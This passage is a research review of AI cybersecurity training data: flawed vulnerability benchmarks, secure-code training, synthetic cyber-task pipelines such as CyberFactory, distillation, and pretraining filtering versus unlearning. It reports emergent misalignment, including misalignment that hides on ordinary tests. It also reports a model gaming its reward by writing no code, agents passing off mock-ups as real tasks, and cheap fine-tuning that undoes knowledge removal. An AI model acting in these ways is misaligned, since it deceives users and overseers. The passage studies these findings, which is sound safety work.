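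Ding and colleagues trained StarCoder2, an open-weight code model with 7 billion parameters, on Big-Vul and on PrimeVul.

| Trained on | Tested on | Accuracy | F1 | Pairs correct |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Big-Vul | Big-Vul | 96.2% | 68.3% | 35.2% |
| Big-Vul | PrimeVul | 97.1% | 3.1% | 0.9% |
| PrimeVul | PrimeVul | 97.0% | 18.1% | 2.3% |

Accuracy rose slightly while F1 fell sharply. Only 2.7% of the functions in PrimeVul's test set are vulnerable, so a program that always answered "not vulnerable" would be 97.3% accurate without finding any vulnerabilities. A program that flagged every function would get an F1 of about 5%, which is higher than the F1 of the model trained on Big-Vul.

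The paper's abstract highlights the fall from 68% to 3%. This shows that a detector trained on Big-Vul is almost useless on better data, but part of the fall comes from training on one dataset and testing on another. Comparing the first and last rows is fairer, and F1 still falls by 50 points. Some of that drop may come from vulnerable functions being rarer in PrimeVul, which lowers a detector's precision just as it does a filter's. The team tried to correct for the imbalance by training a smaller model with a penalty up to 40 times as heavy for missed vulnerabilities. F1 rose by a few points, but with false alarms capped at 0.5% of safe functions, the model still missed about 90% of the vulnerable ones.

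Ding and colleagues corrected the labels, removed the duplicates and changed the split all at once, so it is unclear how much each change contributed. Chen and colleagues offer some evidence that random splits matter a lot. One of their models scored an F1 of 49% on projects that also appeared in its training data and 9.4% on projects that did not. They also found that adding data helps only up to a point. Their best model's F1 rose from 11.8% to 46.9% when they trained it on all the earlier datasets instead of CVEfixes alone, but adding DiverseVul raised it only to 47.2%.

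Even with perfect labels, a single function often doesn't contain enough information to show whether it is vulnerable. Risse and colleagues give the example of a function in TensorFlow, Google's machine-learning library, that divides by a number it receives from elsewhere in the program and crashes if that number is zero. The code that calls the function may already rule out zero, but the dataset doesn't include that code. The researchers concluded that more than 90% of the functions in the most popular datasets can't be judged without such context. Yet a simple classifier given only word counts scored about as well as the leading detectors, which suggests that those detectors had learned accidental patterns in the data.

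### Where detection stands now

Much larger models still do badly on paired functions. In *A Function-Level Vulnerability Score Measures Flag Rate More Than the Model*, Cichoń and Dmitruk (2026) tested 68 models, including Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 and OpenAI's GPT-5.2, on pairs from PrimeVul and other sources. The models got between 0% and 27% of the pairs right. On 200 pairs from PrimeVul alone, Opus 4.8 got 9% and GPT-5.2 got 8%. In 2024, Ding and colleagues measured 13% for GPT-4 on PrimeVul's pairs.

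F1 does not reveal this failure. Suppose a detector ignores the code and flags each function at random with probability *p*. On a test with equal numbers of vulnerable and repaired functions, its precision is ½ and its recall is *p*, so its F1 is 2*p*/(1 + 2*p*). If it flags every function, its F1 is 67%, although it gets no pair right. GPT-5.2 also scored 67%, the highest F1 of the seven models that the team tested through commercial services, but it flagged both functions in 82% of pairs and got 11% of pairs right.

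The random detector also gets a share *p*(1 − *p*) of pairs right and the same share exactly backwards, so Cichoń and Dmitruk subtracted the share of backwards pairs from the share of correct ones. For 37 of the 68 models, the result was indistinguishable from zero. Opus 4.8 scored 16 points, and the best models scored about 22. Seven models that their developers had tuned for security scored between −3 and +4 points, while Qwen3-8B, a small general model, scored about 10. The security tuning apparently did not help with this task, although the comparison doesn't control for the models those developers started from.

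A further experiment suggests that the models detect more than their written answers show. The researchers trained a simple classifier on the models' internal activations, the numbers a model computes as it reads. For pairs of nearly equal length, the classifier gave the vulnerable function the higher score 78% of the time, whereas the six models' written answers ranked pairs correctly only 50% to 57% of the time. But when the patch had removed code, the classifier's accuracy fell to about 55%. It may mostly have learned to detect added checks, which is another side effect of how people build these datasets. Patches usually add code, and calling the shorter function vulnerable would be right for 87.5% of the pairs.

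*Are Frontier LLMs Ready for Cybersecurity?* (2026) compared six frontier models with two specialised ones, and the specialised models did better. When judging single functions, the frontier models wrongly flagged 10% to 50% of the safe ones, while a specialised defensive model flagged 9.7% and had a precision of 90%. In tests on five running web applications, the frontier models found 4% to 8% of the known flaws, or 10% to 19% with the help of security tools. Specialised agents that followed a structured testing method found more than half of the flaws in each family of weakness, which suggests that working method matters as well as knowledge.

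A yes-or-no question about one function is a hard test of whether a model notices a small change, but it is a poor guide to how well the model finds vulnerabilities as an agent. Kimi K2.7 solved more than half of the tasks in the CyberGym test described earlier, in which a model has the whole program, a description of the flaw and the chance to run its attempts. The yes-or-no question provides none of these.

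### Teaching models to write safer code

Labelled code can also be used defensively, to stop models from writing insecure code. A model trained on public code learns which code is likely to come next, whether or not it is safe. For example, Python programmers can read YAML files, a common format for settings, with either `yaml.load` or the more cautious `yaml.safe_load`. If most public examples use `yaml.load`, a model will tend to suggest it. This plausibly explains why models write insecure code, but the secure-coding studies below start from models that are already trained, so they don't test the explanation by varying the public code in pretraining.

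Insecure coding habits are easy to measure. In *PurpCode*, Liu, Diwan and colleagues (2025) tested Qwen2.5-14B, a general open-weight model, on the CodeLMSec prompt set and found that only 39.6% of its answers had no flaws that an automatic checker could detect.

Real vulnerability fixes provide little training data for secure coding. Xu, Su and colleagues (2024) report in *ProSec* that an earlier project, SafeCoder, extracted only 465 usable examples from 145 million commits. They argue that programmers avoid most insecure practices before committing code, so the corrections never become public. Both teams therefore generated most of their data.

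Liu and colleagues collected 91,974 samples of supposedly vulnerable code from a public vulnerability database, older datasets and a language model instructed to break specific security rules. They kept the 7,288 that a static analyser (a program that looks for known flaws without running the code) confirmed as vulnerable. The analyser confirmed only about 3% of the samples they had translated into Python from other languages. Wrong labels in the older datasets may partly explain this low rate, but translation can also remove a flaw, and the analyser only recognises flaws it has rules for.

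They then had a language model turn the confirmed examples into about 69,000 coding requests likely to lead to similar mistakes. Some describe an ordinary task, some supply the harmless beginning of a program, and others ask for changes to code that is already flawed. Training on these requests began with worked answers that named the relevant security rules before giving the code. The team kept only answers that passed automatic checks. Reinforcement learning followed, with the analyser checking the model's code for flaws and ordinary programming tests checking whether it worked.

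An answer with no code contains no vulnerabilities, so early versions of the model learned to earn the reward by writing nothing. The team then gave full reward only for secure code and 0.8 for a refusal, so refusing still earned more than writing vulnerable code. They also mixed in harmless security questions and penalised the model for refusing them.

The next table compares Qwen2.5-14B before training with versions trained by three methods. All figures are percentages, and higher is better.

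| Test | Before | SafeCoder | ProSec | PurpCode |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Secure code (CyberSecEval) | 64.9 | 74.4 | 75.5 | 76.6 |
| Secure code (CodeLMSec) | 39.6 | 97.9 | 52.1 | 98.4 |
| Code both working and secure (CWEval) | 48.0 | 20.0 | 56.0 | 52.0 |
| Harmless security requests answered | 90.1 | 26.3 | 94.3 | 97.9 |
| Correct programs (HumanEval+) | 79.9 | 48.8 | 82.3 | 82.4 |
| Correct programs (MBPP+) | 68.5 | 59.0 | 70.9 | 66.4 |

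PurpCode made the model's code much safer by these measures and hardly changed its general programming ability, which rose by 2.5 points on one test and fell by 2.1 on the other. SafeCoder did almost as well as PurpCode on CodeLMSec, but the resulting model refused most harmless requests and wrote far fewer correct programs, which is why usefulness has to be measured too. Liu and colleagues ran the rival methods themselves, and the developers of those methods might have got better results.

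The gain from PurpCode looks smaller on CWEval, which runs the code and requires it to be both secure and correct. CWEval scores move in steps of four points, which suggests about 25 tasks, so PurpCode solved perhaps one more than the original model and one fewer than ProSec. The CyberSecEval result relies on the same analyser that supplied the reward in training. CodeLMSec uses a different analyser, so the improvement there probably did not come only from learning one tool's rules.

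ProSec relies more on the model's own mistakes. Xu and colleagues used a language model to combine ordinary programming tasks with situations that invite a particular weakness, then collected flawed answers from the model they wanted to improve. They showed that model the flaw, asked it to repair the code, and trained it to prefer the repaired version. This training alone could make the model add unnecessary security checks, so the team also included examples in which the ordinary answer was preferred. In their own tests, models trained this way were 25% to 35% more secure than models trained on SafeCoder's data.

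### When insecure code changes more than coding

Training on insecure code can also affect how a model behaves outside programming. In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues reported that models fine-tuned to write insecure code also praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice. The researchers called this emergent misalignment.

*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) describes a dataset of 6,000 requests for help with Python, each answered with vulnerable code. The users had not asked for insecure code, and the answers did not mention the flaws. The researchers then asked a model trained on the dataset unrelated open-ended questions, such as how to make money quickly.

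*Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) summarises the original experiment's two main controls. Models fine-tuned on secure code did not start to misbehave, so fine-tuning on code alone was not enough to cause the effect. Models fine-tuned on insecure code also did not misbehave when the user in the training examples had requested that code for educational purposes. This suggests that the model learned something from the deception, which may have trained it to act like an assistant that secretly harms its users.

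Other teams have since repeated the main result. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) reports that training on insecure code raised GPT-4o's rate of bad behaviour by 23.1 percentage points on a test of deception, 19.5 on TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common falsehoods, and 13.4 on a broader test of alignment. In *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026), researchers fine-tuned two OpenAI models and two of Alibaba's Qwen models on matched sets of insecure and secure code. Alignment scores fell in all four after training on the insecure set. But *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* also cites an earlier team that found no such effect in Qwen3-32B. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* found that bad advice in other fields had an even larger effect than insecure code.

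Mixing harmless data with insecure code can hide the resulting misalignment without removing it. Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, trained GPT-4o on insecure code mixed with ordinary helpful conversations. On the usual questions, it gave misaligned answers less than 0.4% of the time, even when 90% of the training data was insecure code. When asked to format its answers as Python text, however, it gave misaligned answers 22.3% of the time after training on 20% insecure code and 25.0% after training on 90%. For GPT-4.1, the corresponding rates were 31.2% and 43.3%. Some misalignment remained in models trained on only 5% insecure code, and in models trained on 10,000 helpful conversations after the insecure code.

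The educational control was also weaker than it had seemed. GPT-4.1 trained on that dataset behaved well on ordinary questions but badly when a question mentioned an educational purpose. Giving a reason for the insecure code in the training data therefore reduces the risk without eliminating it.

For people who build security datasets, how flawed code is used in training probably matters more than whether it is present. PrimeVul is used to train detectors to identify flawed code, and ProSec presents it as the worse of two answers, whereas Betley and colleagues trained models to produce it for unsuspecting users. Public repositories fall in between, because their flaws are mostly accidental and surrounded by sound code. The experiments by Betley and colleagues used consistently insecure answers, so they do not show whether accidental flaws at their natural rate have a similar effect.

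## CyberFactory: synthetic training tasks built from real vulnerabilities

Labels on functions are often wrong, and a detector trained on them never runs the code. CyberFactory, which Yang and colleagues published in August 2026, starts from similar public records but turns each vulnerability into a task that a computer can grade. A teacher model tries to crash the flawed program, and the team keeps its trajectory only if an automatic check confirms that the attempt succeeded. Yang and colleagues fine-tuned Alibaba's open-weight model Qwen 3.5 on these trajectories to produce OpenAegis.

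### From a public record to a task

Each crash task needs a short description of the flaw and two builds (runnable versions) of the program, one from just before the repair and one from just after it. The amount of work depends on where the vulnerability comes from.

The easiest source was ARVO, a collection of more than 6,100 vulnerabilities whose makers had already packaged both builds with an input that triggers the flaw. ARVO draws on OSS-Fuzz, a Google service that tests open-source software by fuzzing, which means feeding a program huge numbers of random inputs and watching for crashes. *CyberGym* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2025) reports that OSS-Fuzz has found over 13,000 vulnerabilities since 2016. For OSS-Fuzz records that were not already packaged, Yang and colleagues had to find the repair themselves. They used a binary search, which tests the middle version in a series of commits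 to see whether it still crashes, then keeps halving the series until only the repairing commit is left.

Ordinary CVE records took the most work because they list the affected versions but don't come with a runnable program. The team kept records that named a weakness type, used the version numbers to find the commit that fixed the flaw, and built the program from the code immediately before and after that commit.

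They then let models attempt these tasks and discarded any that a model could solve by simply writing a PoC. During this trial, the models received extra clues, such as the weakness type or details of the crash, which the team removed before collecting training data. The models had therefore failed the remaining tasks even with more help than the teacher would get. Discarding easy tasks makes sense, since a model learns little from practising what it can already do. But the teacher fails more often on hard tasks, so each training example takes more attempts to produce.

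The team used the developers' commit message as the task description when it explained the flaw well. When the message was vague, a language model wrote a description from the fix and other evidence about the flaw.

### Questions that start from the answer

CyberFactory also generates patching tasks and security questions. A language model that generates both a question and its answer will sometimes produce a false answer, so Yang and colleagues first took the answer from the result of running a program, the structure of the code, or an authoritative report. A language model then generated a question to match. For example, if a crash report lists the function in which a program failed, the model can generate a description of the program and the input, followed by a question about where the crash occurs.

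Another model checked that the answer matched the source, that the question did not reveal it, and that no other answer was possible. The team dropped questions that failed twice. This method prevents made-up answers but not mistakes in the reports and test results on which the questions are based.

### The two-sided check

For crash tasks, CyberFactory uses the CyberGym rule that an input must crash the unrepaired build but not the repaired one. Both builds include a sanitizer, which adds checks that stop the program and print a report when it misuses memory. Without a sanitizer, many memory errors would go unnoticed because the program would keep running.

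The rule is easy to apply and needs no human judge, but it rejects some valuable work. When Wang and colleagues tested models on CyberGym, 759 of the inputs they produced also crashed the repaired program. Investigating these inputs revealed nine previously unknown vulnerabilities and 18 repairs that had not fully fixed the original flaw. A training pipeline with the same rule would discard such attempts as failures. The rule can also accept an input for the wrong reason, for example when one commit fixed two flaws and the input triggers the one that the description doesn't mention. Wang and colleagues tried to prevent this by excluding commits whose messages described more than one fix.

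*MiMo-V2.6* (2026), a report on a model from the Chinese company Xiaomi, describes a stricter check for reinforcement learning. The check accepts an input only if the sanitizer reports the same type of error in the same place as it did for the original vulnerability. The task description comes from that original sanitizer report, so it can't contradict the check. *MiMo-V2.6* says that CyberGym's descriptions, which a language model wrote from commit messages, are often too broad or wrong. Wang and colleagues did filter out uninformative descriptions, and human reviewers of 300 tasks found that this filter was right 96% of the time. The two teams may have different standards for what a description should contain. *MiMo-V2.6* names the exact function in which the program must crash, which probably makes its tasks easier as well as clearer.

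### A teacher with written guidance

The teacher was GLM 5.2, an open-weight model that solved 43.3% of CyberGym's tasks without help. Yang and colleagues gave it a "skill", a general written procedure for analysing vulnerabilities. The skill covers inspecting the program, exploring possible inputs with suitable tools, checking the evidence and changing approach after a failure. It does not include solutions to specific tasks.

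GLM 5.2 used the recommended kind of exploration in only 3.8% of its trajectories without the skill, compared with 99.9% with it. With the skill, its success rate rose to 46.5%, even though the team cut the time for each attempt from 60 minutes to 15. If every attempt used all its time, an hour of running the teacher would produce about 0.43 successful trajectories without the skill and 1.86 with it. The true difference is probably smaller, because successful attempts can finish early, but the skill clearly reduced the time needed to produce training data.

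### What the CyberGym result isolates

The median CyberGym task provides a 24-word description and a program of about 387,000 lines, in which the eventual fix changed seven lines. Wang and colleagues' best result in 2025 was 22.0%, from GPT-5 on a sample of 300 tasks. With an hour per task, Qwen 3.5 scored 29.6% before fine-tuning and 58.1% after, higher than both its teacher and Kimi K2.7 (51.7%). The strongest closed models score higher. A web summary of Anthropic's results, also titled *CyberGym*, gives 51% for Claude Opus 4.5, 67% for Claude Opus 4.6 and 83% for Claude Mythos Preview, although Anthropic may have used different tools and time limits.

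Yang and colleagues tested OpenAegis and Qwen 3.5 with the same tools, instructions and time limit, so the gain of 28.5 points came from the fine-tuning. The experiment doesn't show which part of the fine-tuning mattered, because the team changed several things at once. They did not train a comparison model on trajectories from an unguided teacher, or on the same amount of ordinary programming work.

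Context handling complicates the comparison with other models. The software summarised the working history whenever it filled 90% of the model's context window. When the software kept the full history instead, OpenAegis's score fell six points to 52.1%, a drop almost as large as its lead over Kimi K2.7. Kimi K2.7 presumably had summaries too, since all the models ran in the same software, but OpenAegis had also trained on trajectories that contained them.

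Training changed how OpenAegis worked. It used the kind of exploration described in the skill 1.32 times per task on average, compared with 0.01 times for Qwen 3.5, although neither model had the written procedure during the test. It also compiled programs with a sanitizer far more often, and it submitted five or more candidate inputs in 2.0% of its trajectories, down from 10.4%. This suggests that it learned a way of working and not just facts about particular programs.

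A possible overlap between training and test data is a more serious problem. Of CyberGym's 1,507 tasks, 1,368 come from ARVO and the other 139 from OSS-Fuzz, and CyberFactory draws on both. Yang and colleagues do not describe removing CyberGym's tasks from the training data. If they left them in, OpenAegis may have trained on successful solutions to some of the test tasks, and the 28.5-point gain would overstate its improvement on unfamiliar programs.

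Wang and colleagues looked for a milder form of this problem by comparing four models' success rates on vulnerabilities disclosed before and after each model's training data ended. They found no significant difference. But those models' training data included at most the code and public reports from the web, which are much less helpful than a complete worked solution. The change in OpenAegis's behavior makes it unlikely that memorization explains the whole gain. A test on vulnerabilities disclosed after its training, or from projects outside ARVO and OSS-Fuzz, would give a better estimate.

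CyberGym also covers only memory errors, mostly in C and C++ programs, so OpenAegis's score is weak evidence of how well it handles flaws in web applications. A web application with a flaw often keeps running normally while it gives an attacker data they shouldn't have.

### Earlier synthetic approaches

Three earlier projects used the same basic approach, training a small model on a larger model's output. Each used Qwen3-32B, an open-weight model less than a tenth the size of Qwen 3.5, as one of its student models.

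| Project | Where the teacher worked | Trajectories | Test | Score before and after (%) |
|---|---|---:|---|---:|
| Cyber-Zero | Simulated terminal | 9,464 | Three CTF tests | 22.0 → 33.4 |
| CTF-Dojo | Real CTF challenges | 486 | The same CTF tests | 22.0 → 31.9 |
| CVE-Factory | Real programs rebuilt from CVEs | about 4,000 | LiveCVEBench | 5.3 → 35.8 |
| CyberFactory | Real programs, mostly with memory errors | not reported | CyberGym | 29.6 → 58.1 |

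The tests differ in difficulty, so the gains show how much each project improved its own student model but not which project worked best. Only Cyber-Zero and CTF-Dojo used the same student model and tests.

*Cyber-Zero* (Zhuo, Wang and colleagues, 2025) used no working programs. Competition organisers often take their challenges offline, but contestants' write-ups stay on the web. The team collected 6,188 write-ups and, for each one, had two copies of the model DeepSeek-V3 simulate an attempt at the challenge. One copy played a contestant and was given only the challenge. The other played the computer's terminal and was given the write-up and the hidden flag, so it could make up plausible replies to the contestant's commands and give a hint when the contestant got stuck. The team kept the attempts that ended with the correct flag.

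This method recreates the failed attempts that write-ups usually leave out, and it takes few resources. Its weakness is that nobody ran the commands. A trajectory can reach the right flag through a step that would fail on a real computer, because the simulated terminal's output is generated with the solution already available.

*Training Language Model Agents to Find Vulnerabilities with CTF-Dojo* (Zhuo, Wang and colleagues, 2025) replaced the simulation with 658 working challenges from a teaching archive at Arizona State University. The teacher models still received write-ups as hints, with the flags removed, and the team then deleted the write-ups from the trajectories. The hints raised the average number of challenges a model solved from 168 to 217. Changing incidental details of the environment between attempts also helped, partly because a fresh setup sometimes avoided an error in an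 earlier one. The teacher models produced 1,006 successful trajectories, and the team kept at most two per challenge so that easy ones would not dominate.

CTF-Dojo's 486 trajectories improved Qwen3-32B nearly as much as Cyber-Zero's 9,464 did. On a set of high-school challenges, the 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 scored 60.4% before training and 71.4% after training on CTF-Dojo. It scored 58.2% after training on a tenth of Cyber-Zero's challenges, which would supply roughly twice as many trajectories as CTF-Dojo. CTF-Dojo's trajectories came from real execution and Cyber-Zero's were simulated, but the projects also used different challenges and teachers, so real execution may not account for all of this difference. Still, a few hundred checked trajectories seem to help much more than the same number of simulated ones.

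*CVE-Factory* (Luo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) builds tasks about repairing vulnerabilities. A group of AI agents turns a CVE record into a vulnerable program, a complaint written as if by a user, and two sets of tests. One set checks that the vulnerability is gone, and the other that the program still works. Different agents write the tests and build the program. The builder can't see the tests, so it can't easily fake a program that merely passes them. Building a task took 48 minutes on average, compared with 5 to 24 hours for a human expert.

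Some agents still faked their work. Luo and colleagues ran the system on 554 recent CVEs, and it reported success on 499, but 187 of these failed human review. The most common fault, found in 94 cases, was a mock-up in place of the real software, although the real software was unavailable in 42 of those cases. Some early agents had judged the real program too complicated, and later ones, including the agent responsible for quality control, accepted that judgment. The 312 sound tasks amount to 56% of the records attempted. The paper reports 66.2% because it excludes records that Luo and colleagues considered impossible to reproduce.

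The value of an automatic check therefore depends on the quality of the task. If the vulnerable program is a mock-up, a model can pass every test without learning anything about the real one. CyberFactory's patching tasks follow CVE-Factory's method, so they could have the same flaw. Its tasks from ARVO are less likely to have it, since they start from real crashes in real software.

All three earlier projects took steps to keep test material out of training. Cyber-Zero left out write-ups from the competitions covered by its tests, CTF-Dojo removed three overlapping challenges, and CVE-Factory chose its additional CVEs to avoid every test set. This makes CVE-Factory's gains easier to trust than CyberFactory's, even though CVE-Factory's student model was much weaker overall.

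### Learning security from another model's work

In distillation, the student learns to predict the teacher's next action from everything that happened before it. Over many trajectories, it learns which files the teacher opens, when it runs a test and how it reacts to an error. A student can acquire security skill this way even if its developer never collected an advisory, a textbook or a write-up, because the teacher has already learned from that material and its actions reflect it.

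Training on trajectories that aren't about security can also improve a model's cyber capabilities. Luo and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-32B on 4,000 trajectories from SETA, a set of 400 general terminal tasks, and its score on LiveCVEBench rose from 5.3% to 21.7%. The same number of vulnerability-repair trajectories raised it to 35.8%, so the general tasks produced a little over half as much improvement. Part of the difference may be due to variety, since the repair trajectories covered over 1,000 CVEs, compared with SETA's 400 tasks. The two fine-tuned models scored within about a point of each other on a general test of terminal work.

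This is some of the best evidence so far on whether cyber capability comes from security data or general skill, and it suggests that both matter. But not every kind of programming practice improves cyber capability. SWE-agent-LM-32B, a model specialised in fixing reported software bugs, solved 12.7% of Zhuo and colleagues' CTF challenges, while a general Qwen2.5 model of the same size solved 23.2%. Wang and colleagues found that three models specialised in fixing bugs solved no more than 2% of CyberGym. Narrow training on one kind of repair may make a model worse at unfamiliar work, whereas SETA's tasks probably teach habits that are useful almost anywhere.

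A student can also outperform its teacher. OpenAegis scored 58.1% and its teacher scored 46.5% with the skill, although the teacher had less time for each attempt. Cyber-Zero's best student scored 33.4% on the CTF tests, compared with 30.3% for DeepSeek-V3. The automatic check helps explain this, because the student trains only on the teacher's successful attempts, even if the teacher succeeds just one time in three.

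The teacher doesn't have to be stronger than the student. *CyberForge* produced 1,034 injected vulnerabilities and used two teachers, GPT-5.4-mini and the open-weight model Gemma 4 31B. Gemma 4 31B was also one of the students, and it got better at patching even when it learned from its own trajectories. Learning from GPT-5.4-mini helped more, raising its score from 58.0% to 72.7%, about the same as GPT-5.4-mini's own score. A developer with enough tasks and a reliable check can therefore improve a model's security skill without any outside source of knowledge.

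OpenAI and Anthropic restrict the use of their models for distillation, so Zhuo and colleagues avoided both companies' models when they built CTF-Dojo. Luo and colleagues, however, took their trajectories from Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5. *Mastermind* (2026) trained a small Qwen model to plan attempts at CyberGym tasks, starting with examples from Claude Code and Codex, the two companies' coding agents.

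Distillation makes it harder to withhold cyber capability through data curation. A filter that looks for security documents would miss a trajectory in which a model debugs a program, and the developer may not know what data the teacher model was trained on. Developers who want to limit a model's hacking skill, as Moonshot did with Kimi K3.1 Pro, have to consider trajectories and practice tasks as well as text.

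### A defensive pipeline with offensive uses

Yang and colleagues present OpenAegis as a defensive model, but they measured only its ability to make vulnerable programs crash. They also trained it on patching and security questions but left a rigorous evaluation of both to future work. A suitable patching test already existed in *CyberGym-E2E* (Shi, Rheem and colleagues, 2026), which uses 920 real vulnerabilities and covers finding, triggering and repairing flaws.

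Triggering a crash has defensive uses. Developers who receive a vague report need to reproduce the problem before they can fix it, and afterwards they need an input to test the repair. Besides the nine unknown vulnerabilities that turned up by accident, Wang and colleagues found 25 by running models on current software, and reported all 34 to the developers. But an attacker can use the same ability against computers whose owners have not installed the patch.

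Yang and colleagues say they released their work mainly because closed models already have advanced cyber capabilities and companies that publish strong open-weight models don't explain how to reproduce their security training. They argue that an open pipeline lets other researchers study useful defensive capabilities and makes it easier to audit where those capabilities come from and where they fail. This is a good argument for publishing the tasks and the method, which outsiders could use to look for overlap with CyberGym, for example, but a weaker one for releasing the model. The team warns in a footnote that OpenAegis carries risks and that its users should be verified, but verification is hard to enforce once people can copy a model and train it further.

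Other teams limited what they released. Luo and colleagues excluded unpatched vulnerabilities, altered high-risk PoCs to make them harder to misuse, and allowed only research use. Wang and colleagues used only vulnerabilities that developers had patched at least three months earlier. These precautions reduce the danger from the particular flaws in a dataset, but they do much less to stop a model from learning general skills that it can apply to new flaws. Zhuo and colleagues acknowledge in both of their papers that their methods make it easier to train capable agents for attack as well as defence.

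A PoC is still some way from an exploit. Wijayadi, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *CyberBinGym*, gave agents compiled programs from before and after a repair, without source code or a description. The best agent identified the flaw in 88% of the 100 tasks but exploited it in only 20%. Training data can narrow this gap. *Feyospace-v1* (2026) reports that a model that could previously only reproduce vulnerabilities made partial progress towards working exploits after fine-tuning on exploit-specific examples, although it did not gain full control of its targets. CyberFactory's crash tasks stop at reproduction because its developers chose a check that rewards only a crash.

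## Removing dangerous knowledge before pretraining: experiments in biology, weapons and medicine

Most of the projects described so far added security material to a model's training. A developer who wants a model to know less about a subject can instead delete the relevant documents before pretraining. The best experiments on this concern biology, weapons and medicine rather than hacking, partly because few researchers can afford to train large models from scratch. A small model can answer some medical exam questions, but it could hardly break into a computer even if its developers removed nothing.

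### Unlearning and the WMDP questions

The main alternative to filtering is unlearning, in which a developer trains a finished model to lose a particular kind of knowledge. This takes much less compute, because the developer doesn't have to repeat pretraining. Researchers often test unlearning with WMDP (Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy), a set of four-option questions on biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. Experts wrote the questions to cover knowledge that is related to dangerous work but fairly harmless in itself. WMDP also includes collections of documents for a model to unlearn. According to *Disentangling Forgetting from Utility* (2026), an ideal unlearned model would score about 25% on WMDP, the same as guessing, and keep its general knowledge.

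A common method is RMU (Representation Misdirection for Unlearning). It trains the model so that text on the unwanted subject produces near-random internal activations, while other text produces roughly the same activations as before.

Unlearning can look very successful on the cyber questions. *Inference-Time Machine Unlearning via Gated Activation Redirection* (2026) describes a related method that redirects a model's activations as it runs. The method cut the cyber score of Zephyr-7B, a small open-weight model, from 43.1% to 26.5%, and lowered its score on MMLU, a broad test of academic subjects, by less than one point.

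But 25% may be too low a target. *Latent Instruction Representation Alignment* (2026) reviewed 128 of the cyber questions and judged that 20 tested nothing dangerous, such as one about which command changes a file's permissions. A model that guessed on the other 108 but kept Zephyr's usual accuracy on those 20 would score about 28%. The 26.5% score therefore suggests that the method also suppressed some everyday computing knowledge, although the gap is small and the estimate is rough.

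A more serious weakness is that anyone who downloads an open-weight model can usually undo unlearning by training the model on the missing subject for a few hundred steps (updates to its parameters). This led several teams to ask whether a model that had never read about the subject would be harder to retrain.

### The Deep Ignorance filter

For *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues trained models from scratch with and without documents related to biological weapons. The team came from the research group EleutherAI, the UK AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford.

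Their filter has two stages. The first uses key terms that the language model Llama 3.3 70B extracted from 24,453 biology documents in the WMDP collection. It keeps any document that contains fewer than two of these terms, which applied to 91.6% of the pretraining documents. The rest go to ModernBERT-Large, a small classifier that the team fine-tuned on 198,184 examples, including biology documents labelled by experts. The classifier distinguishes documents about the unwanted subject from those that only share some of its vocabulary. Because it processes less than a tenth of the documents, it adds less than 1% to the computing needed for training.

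The main experiment, however, used the classifier much less than this design suggests. For both filtered models, the pretraining data was filtered with the keyword list alone, which removed every document it matched, or 8.4% of the total. The "strong" filter also used only the keyword list in mid-training and removed 9.4% of the documents there. The "weak" filter used the classifier, but only in mid-training, where it removed 5.0%. The results therefore mostly show what a crude keyword list can do when a developer is willing to lose a lot of harmless biology text.

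All the models had 6.9 billion parameters and trained on 550 billion tokens. The filtered models trained on a small part of their text twice to reach that total, because filtering had removed some of the data.

### What the filtered models knew

Always picking the longest answer gets 46% of the WMDP biology questions right, so O'Brien and colleagues used two versions that are harder to guess. The first removed every question that other models could answer from the options alone, leaving 868. The second had 1,076 questions and presented each answer separately, measuring the probability the model assigned to it as a continuation of the question.

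The filtered models scored at about chance on the second version. They did worse than the unfiltered model on the first version, but better than models treated with circuit breaking, an unlearning method similar to RMU. Some of their score on the first version may reflect skill at multiple-choice tests more than knowledge of biology.

The team found no loss of general ability, even though the filter deleted one document in twelve. The filtered models did about as well as the unfiltered one on the non-biology parts of MMLU and on tests of common sense and reading. But the same filtering might reduce the general ability of a stronger model. These models were weak by current standards, since the team trained them only until the unfiltered one passed 50% on the ordinary WMDP biology questions.

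O'Brien and colleagues also tried teaching the models false biology. They had Claude 3.7 Sonnet rewrite the WMDP documents to include errors, then added the rewritten versions to mid-training. This worked no better than filtering alone, and fine-tuning on the false documents often raised the filtered models' scores. The team suspects that text about biology made the models better at guessing, even though its content was wrong.

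### How much retraining a filter withstands

To test whether an attacker could restore the missing knowledge, the team fine-tuned each model on the WMDP biology documents for 10,000 steps, or 305 million tokens. The filtered models still resisted relearning it at the end. The team estimates that they withstood more than ten times as much retraining as the best earlier safeguards.

A second test used ordinary Wikipedia text, which quickly undid circuit breaking even though the text was unrelated to biological weapons. The filtered models' scores did not change. This is good evidence that circuit breaking had only hidden the knowledge, whereas the filtered models had never learned it.

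Still, 10,000 steps is not much work for an attacker. The runs took about 17 hours on two Nvidia H200 processors. In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) estimate that one run cost about $50 and conclude that anyone could reverse the filter for less than $100. That figure is probably too low, because it assumes that 10,000 steps restore everything, and O'Brien and colleagues stopped there before the models had fully recovered the filtered knowledge. But they concede that a few thousand more steps would cost an attacker very little.

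O'Brien and colleagues expect good training data to be harder to obtain. WMDP's documents and questions cost more than $200,000 to produce, and a collection of truly dangerous documents would require rarer expertise.

A filter offers much less protection where the data is easy to get. Maiwald and colleagues removed all viral proteins from the training data of models that learn from protein sequences instead of text. The models got worse at predicting viral proteins but not others, and the gap grew with model size, up to 3 billion parameters. Fine-tuning on the removed sequences, most of which are public, restored the lost performance at a cost of no more than about $80, even for the largest model.

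### When the prompt supplies the knowledge

A model whose pretraining data was filtered can still use the missing information when it appears in the prompt. O'Brien and colleagues had Claude 3.7 Sonnet write 1,000 questions from the abstracts of biology papers. Each question was hard for a non-expert but easy for anyone who had the abstract. The filtered models answered well when the prompt included the abstract.

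Circuit breaking did better on this test. Models treated with it often failed even when given the answer, so O'Brien and colleagues recommend combining it with filtering. But no defence worked when the team fine-tuned a model on biology documents and then gave it the abstract.

How much this weakness matters depends on what the user could do alone. O'Brien and colleagues point out that someone who can find the right paper can read it without a model's help. For a closed model, the weakness can even be useful, because a company could filter the model and give only vetted researchers access to a database of the removed documents.

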